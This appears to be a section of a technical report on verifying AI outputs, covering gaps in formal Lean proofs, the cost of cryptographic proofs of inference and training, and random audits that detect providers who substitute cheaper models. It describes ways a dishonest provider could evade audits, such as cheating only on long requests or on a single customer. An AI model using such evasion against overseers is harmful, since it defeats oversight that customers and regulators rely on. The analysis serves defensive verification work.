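The kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives. Suppose a model turns Bob's question into the Lean statement "6 divides both 30 and 42" and proves it. The proof is valid, but the statement omits the requirement that 6 be the greatest common divisor, so the model could have proved the same thing about 3.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* describes cases in which the proof was valid but the statement had drifted from the intended one. People reviewed the blueprint's mathematical meaning to catch such errors. A statement can also be empty. If it begins "for every number that is both even and odd", a model can prove any conclusion, because no such number exists.

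A bad translation can hurt the honest prover too. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The familiar rule (a − b) + b = a is then false, because with a = 2 and b = 3 the left side is 3. A model asked to prove this rule for all natural numbers cannot succeed, however many tokens it uses. The claim the customer had in mind is true, but someone has to rewrite the statement, for instance with integers, before an honest prover can prove it.

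Software can catch some of these mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) lists several methods, including comparing the meaning of each informal step with its formal counterpart and testing whether two formal versions of a statement imply each other. The second method fails if both versions contain the same mistake, such as leaving out "greatest". Another test gives the system a proof with an invalid step to see whether it silently repairs the argument. If it does, a student who submitted a flawed proof would get back a valid one and conclude that the original reasoning was sound.

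Someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what the customer meant. For the divisor verifier, a person does this once for all later answers. In Lean, each new kind of question needs a new statement, and the reader must also understand the definitions behind it. This usually takes much less time than reading the proof, but it reintroduces human error. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, whereas a tired reader makes mistakes.

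For the contract that needs a lawyer's approval, the main obstacle is formally stating what to prove. To write "a competent lawyer would approve every clause" in Lean, someone would first have to define everything a lawyer might object to. A model could prove narrower claims, such as that no two payment deadlines conflict, but the lawyer would still have to judge the rest.

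## How much proving a frontier provider can afford

A provider can work out how many of its replies it could afford to back with cryptographic proofs of inference, because the overhead of those proofs has been measured. Nobody has measured what debate or formal proof would add to a provider's computing bill.

### The budget formula

Suppose a provider proves a share q of its replies, and each proof takes R times as much compute as the reply itself. The proofs then add q·R to the provider's total compute. Proving one reply in 1,000 at R = 50 adds 0.001 × 50 = 5%. A budget B therefore allows a share of q = B/R:

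| Extra compute allowed | Share at R = 50 | Share at R = 90 | Share at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.011% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Proving a reply with Sable or FlashProve takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute as generating it, depending on the baseline, and proving fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as much as the fine-tuning itself. Even a provider that doubled its compute could prove only about 1 or 2% of its replies. To prove every reply with 10% more compute, it would need proofs that take a tenth as much compute as the replies.

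The formula also applies to other checks. An auditor who holds the weights can rerun a finished reply using about 20 to 33% of the GPU time it took to generate, so a budget of 10% of the GPU time spent generating replies would cover 30 to 50% of them.

### Auditing replies at random

Proving a small share of replies can still deter cheating if the provider doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to prove. If proving a reply takes R = 90 times the compute of generating it, proving q = 0.1% of replies adds 9% to the provider's compute. Suppose the provider answers 100,000 requests and secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of them. An auditor who picks each reply with probability 0.1% misses all 5,000 bad ones with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁵, so the chance of catching at least one is about 99.3%.

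At a given audit rate, the chance of catching at least one bad reply depends on how many there are, not on their share of all replies. If a provider answers 100 million requests and cheats on 5% of them, there are 5 million bad replies, and auditing one reply in a million gives the same 99.3% chance of catching at least one. These audits add only 0.009% to the provider's compute, so checking for widespread cheating is practical for a frontier provider even with today's provers.

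Cheating on a small scale is harder to find. If a provider cheats a single customer on all of its 2,000 requests, auditing one reply in a million has a 0.2% chance of exposing it, while auditing one in 1,000 has an 86% chance. A customer that wants protection needs audits of its own traffic.

The calculation depends on four conditions:

- *The provider commits to its reply before anyone picks the sample.* If it knew the choice in advance, it could use the advertised model for those requests only. In Song's system, the server sends a hash when the reply ends, and the customer or auditor stores the hash before releasing a random seed.
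- *The provider keeps everything it needs to repeat the computation.* This includes the prompt, any hidden instructions and the random seed. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, one session at the workshop discussed how to log inputs and outputs securely for later sampling and recomputation.
- *A missing proof counts as a failure.* Otherwise the provider could report a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a bad reply.
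- *The penalty outweighs the savings.* If an audit catches each bad reply with probability q, the penalty has to be more than 1/q times what the provider saves on one reply. At q = 0.1%, a provider that saves one cent per bad reply must expect to lose more than $10 for each one that an audit catches.

The third condition is a problem for schemes in which honest replies sometimes fail. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the original about the next token at 7 to 9% of positions in encyclopedia text. Suppose 7% of honest replies fail an audit for this reason. A provider that cheats on 5% of its replies would then fail about 11.7% of its audits, even if every bad reply failed. An auditor would need roughly 800 audits to tell the two rates apart with a 1% chance of error in either direction, and could no longer treat a single failure as evidence of cheating.

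Under Song's target, an honest provider would fail to produce a proof for at most about one reply in a million, even when customers write prompts designed to cause failures. Published rules would define which requests the provider may refuse, and a public log would record outages. Song also points out that failures can leak secrets, because whether a proof exists may depend on hidden values inside the model.

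### One important reply

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether a software update is safe to install, and an attacker who has broken into the provider's servers changes that one answer. Auditing one reply in 1,000 will miss the change 99.9% of the time. Even if the audit catches it, the hospital may already have installed the update. The threat of a penalty doesn't deter the attacker, because the penalty falls on the provider.

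The hospital should instead ask for a proof of this reply and wait for it before acting. One proof adds almost nothing to the provider's total compute, so the provider could offer this long before it had enough compute to prove every reply. The hospital should ask only after receiving the reply, so that a dishonest provider can't treat the request as a special case.

### Costs that sampling doesn't reduce

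The provider also has to prepare every reply for a possible audit. If this adds a fraction h to each reply's compute, the total overhead is h + q·R, and lowering q reduces only the q·R term.

For Sable, h is the larger part. Any reply might be audited, so a provider has to serve the integer model to everyone. In Solberg's tests, this would take about 1.7 times as many GPUs as ordinary 8-bit serving, adding about 70% to the compute for the replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 5%. Every customer also gets the integer model's slightly lower accuracy. A legibility tax would also affect every customer if the provider trained its only model to write checkable answers.

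FlashProve adds almost no overhead to ordinary serving, because the provider runs its usual software and stores the text. Song's system falls in between. Its recording of the computation met the target of at most a 3% slowdown in only one of six tests. For random audits, a provider may therefore prefer a prover with a high R and a low h, since at q = 0.01% even an R of 1,000 adds only 10%.

### Dollars per million tokens

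Solberg prices proofs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, a public rate for the GPU he used. At that rate, one proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $15.70 per million tokens. The table uses the same rate for other proofs, although FlashProve and Attestable (a commercial prover that Xia and colleagues list) ran on an H100, which may cost more to rent.

| Proof | Model | Tokens proved per second | Cost per million tokens |
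|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, one text of 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | $15.70 |
| Sable, four such texts together | Qwen2.5-32B | 65 | $10.70 |
| Sable, one text of 16,384 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 | $16.80 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | $13.10 |
| FlashProve, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | $6.30 |

Some models are far cheaper. OpenAI charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to the software developer Willison (2026). At those prices, a request with 3,584 input tokens and 512 output tokens costs about 0.13 cents. A Sable proof for a request of that length costs about 48 times as much.

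A list price includes the provider's profit and may be for a model of a very different size, so it is fairer to compare the cost of proving with the cost of serving. When Solberg served Qwen2.5-32B to 32 customers at once in 8-bit arithmetic, each request of 4,608 tokens took about 1.4 GPU-seconds. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, serving costs about 21 cents per million tokens, compared with roughly $10.70 for the proofs. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about one cent to the 21.

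These figures leave out several things that would make proofs of a frontier model more expensive:

- *Closed weights.* Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights. To hide them, Solberg plans to wrap each proof in further proofs. For a 4,096-token text, the hashing in the first layer alone would add about 6% to the proving time, and he hasn't measured the rest.
- *Larger models.* A model that uses 400 billion parameters for every token has about 12 times as many as Qwen2.5-32B. If proving time grew in proportion, a proof would cost about $190 per million tokens.
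- *Long contexts.* Longer texts take more work per token, and the longest text that Sable has proved has 16,384 tokens.
- *Hidden reasoning.* The proof has to cover text that the customer never sees. In one of Song's tests, the visible answer had 10 tokens, but the proof covered 152, including 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and an 11-token system prompt.

The GPU price also omits the cost of storing and checking the proofs. A million tokens, split into texts of 4,096 tokens each, would need 244 Sable proofs. They would take up about 32 GiB, and one CPU core would need about 76 minutes to check them.

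A flagship model usually costs more per token than Luna, so its provider can afford a more expensive proof. If its price were ten times Luna's, a proof at Sable's current cost would be about five times the price of the request instead of 48 times. But a flagship model is probably also larger than Qwen2.5-32B, so its proofs would cost more too.

### Budgets that researchers have proposed

Song budgets at most as much compute for proving as for serving. Because FlashProve-Next has an overhead factor of about 103, Song would prove at most 1% of replies. Song calls this a temporary measure and lists as future work proving full replies from larger models without relying on 1% audits.

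But the factor of 103 compares the proof with a GPU serving only one customer. In another of Song's tests, on a smaller GPU, the same model produced 356 tokens per second for one customer and 8,468 for 32 customers, about 24 times as many. Compared with a similarly busy server, the factor would be about 2,400, and proving 1% of replies would take about 24 times as much compute as serving them all. Song's budget would then cover only about one reply in 2,400.

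Researchers have set a much tighter limit on overhead for training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way for a company to show a regulator how it trained a model, for instance that it stayed below a legal cap on computation. They argue that the scheme makes economic sense only if the overhead is a single-digit percentage. For the $100 million training run they assume, a 5% overhead would cost $5 million, while doubling the compute would cost another $100 million.

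Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the company publishes fingerprints of its data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
2. At every step, the GPUs compute fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values in each layer. A separate device records fingerprints of the traffic between machines, so the company can't invent a training run that never took place.
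3. An auditor picks a step and some random values from it. The company loads the stored weights, reruns the step and proves that these values are correct.

The auditor checks 4,605 values. If 1% of the values are wrong, the chance that all the checked ones are right is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

Most of the overhead comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same result on every run, which the researchers estimate adds 1.6 to 8.2% to the cost of training. The fingerprints add 0.5 to 1.5%. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 81 terabytes, which adds less than 0.1%. The total is about 2 to 10%, so the upper end only just meets the target. The researchers expect the proofs themselves to cost less than 1% of the training budget.

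An earlier estimate, cited in the same paper, put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times the plain run. The new figure is so much lower mainly because the company proves only a few thousand values from selected steps rather than the whole computation. This is enough to expose a large deviation. If a tenth of the steps were false, checking 100 random steps would almost certainly find one. But if the company altered a single step out of a million, for example to train on one forbidden batch of data, checking 100 random steps would miss it 99.99% of the time.

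The 2 to 10% figure is also a projection. The researchers took the overhead of exact repeatability from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Larger runs often split single matrix products across several GPUs, and the available methods for making that repeatable lose 64 to 89% of the bandwidth between the GPUs. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which many frontier models use. The researchers think a working prototype would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

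### Proving a training step or auditing the result

Full proofs of training are much further from a single-digit percentage overhead. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. At that rate, 1,000 steps on the largest model would take about four minutes to run and almost three days to prove. These figures are for LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Proofs of ordinary training have to cover more computation because it updates all the weights.

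Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per LoRA step on texts of 2,048 tokens. Their system combines the proofs for all steps into one 4 to 6 megabyte proof, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The two results are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the size of the second system's model as unreported, and that system used two to four GPUs instead of one. Its approximations also raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3%.

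A regulator may care more about the finished model than about each step that produced it. In *zkLLMPoT*, an auditor chooses a test, such as how well the model predicts medical text or how strongly it favours refusing harmful requests, and sets the range of acceptable scores. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the company has committed to the weights, so the company can't train on them. The company then proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights.

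The amount of computation this audit needs doesn't depend on the length of training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, so 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours. Proving 100,000 LoRA steps at 249 seconds each would take about 288 days. The audit is also done only once, while inference needs a new proof for every reply.

But the audit proves much less. A company could exceed a limit on computation, or train on data it had no right to use, and still pass. It could also pass the audit with one model and serve another, unless it used the same commitment when proving its replies to customers.

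### Latency and memory

Proofs for random audits aren't needed immediately. The provider could run them at night or whenever demand is low, so 9% more compute might not require 9% more GPUs. Latency is a bigger problem for AI agents that make many calls in sequence and need each proof before acting. An agent that makes 50 calls and waits 92.5 seconds for each proof would spend about 77 minutes waiting. Spreading each proof over more GPUs would shorten the wait, but the provider would need enough free GPUs at that moment.

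Memory use is harder to reduce by proving a smaller sample, because even one proof has to fit on the provider's machines. Sable's proof of 16,384 tokens used 72 GiB of GPU memory and 175 GiB of main memory. Song estimates that a straightforward version of FlashProve-Next would need about 190,000 gigabytes for a text of 32,768 tokens, even with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. A redesign should reduce the number of values in the proof several hundredfold.

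Until provers can handle long texts, random audits have to exclude them. A dishonest provider could then answer short requests honestly and save money by cheating on long ones, which are the most expensive to serve. An auditor could check the long requests by rerunning them or by requiring trusted hardware.

### Who pays?

If the provider spreads the cost of audits over all its customers, each pays slightly more, and a competitor that offers no audits can undercut the provider. If only customers who ask for proofs pay, the provider's ordinary price stays the same. But an audit deters cheating against everyone, so each customer has a reason to let others pay for it. A contract could require the customer to pay for a proof that passes and the provider to pay a penalty for one that fails.

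Some providers may choose to pay for proofs so they can detect tampering on their own servers. A regulator could also remove the advantage of skipping audits by requiring them of every large provider.

### Every reply or a sample?

The case for proving every reply is that customers use replies one at a time. Anthropic presents FlashProve as a step towards letting a provider prove that its model produced each reply. Such proofs would expose a single altered reply as well as a dishonest business practice, and customers wouldn't have to trust a chip maker or an auditor. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

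The argument for methods with less overhead is that most customers don't need so much assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* calls the overhead of full proofs prohibitive and proposes checking random paths through the computation instead. Trusted hardware covers every reply and typically slows well-configured servers by a few percent, so it fits within even a 10% overhead limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a weakness in an international agreement, where countries may not trust each other's suppliers.

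Sampling is the better choice for detecting large-scale model substitution. A provider has to swap models often to save money, so a few hundred audits will probably expose it. Against tampering with single replies, the most a provider could afford now is hardware protection combined with proofs on request. The customer would still have to trust the chip for every reply it didn't ask the provider to prove.

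Faster software alone won't make it practical to prove every reply. Even if Sable's 92.5-second proof reached Solberg's theoretical time of 38 seconds, the compute for proving a reply would fall only from 90 times the compute for generating it to about 37 times. A provider that proved every reply would still need about 38 times as much compute as one that proved none. Making a proof take less compute than the reply would require a proof system that commits to far fewer values, or chips much better suited to its arithmetic.
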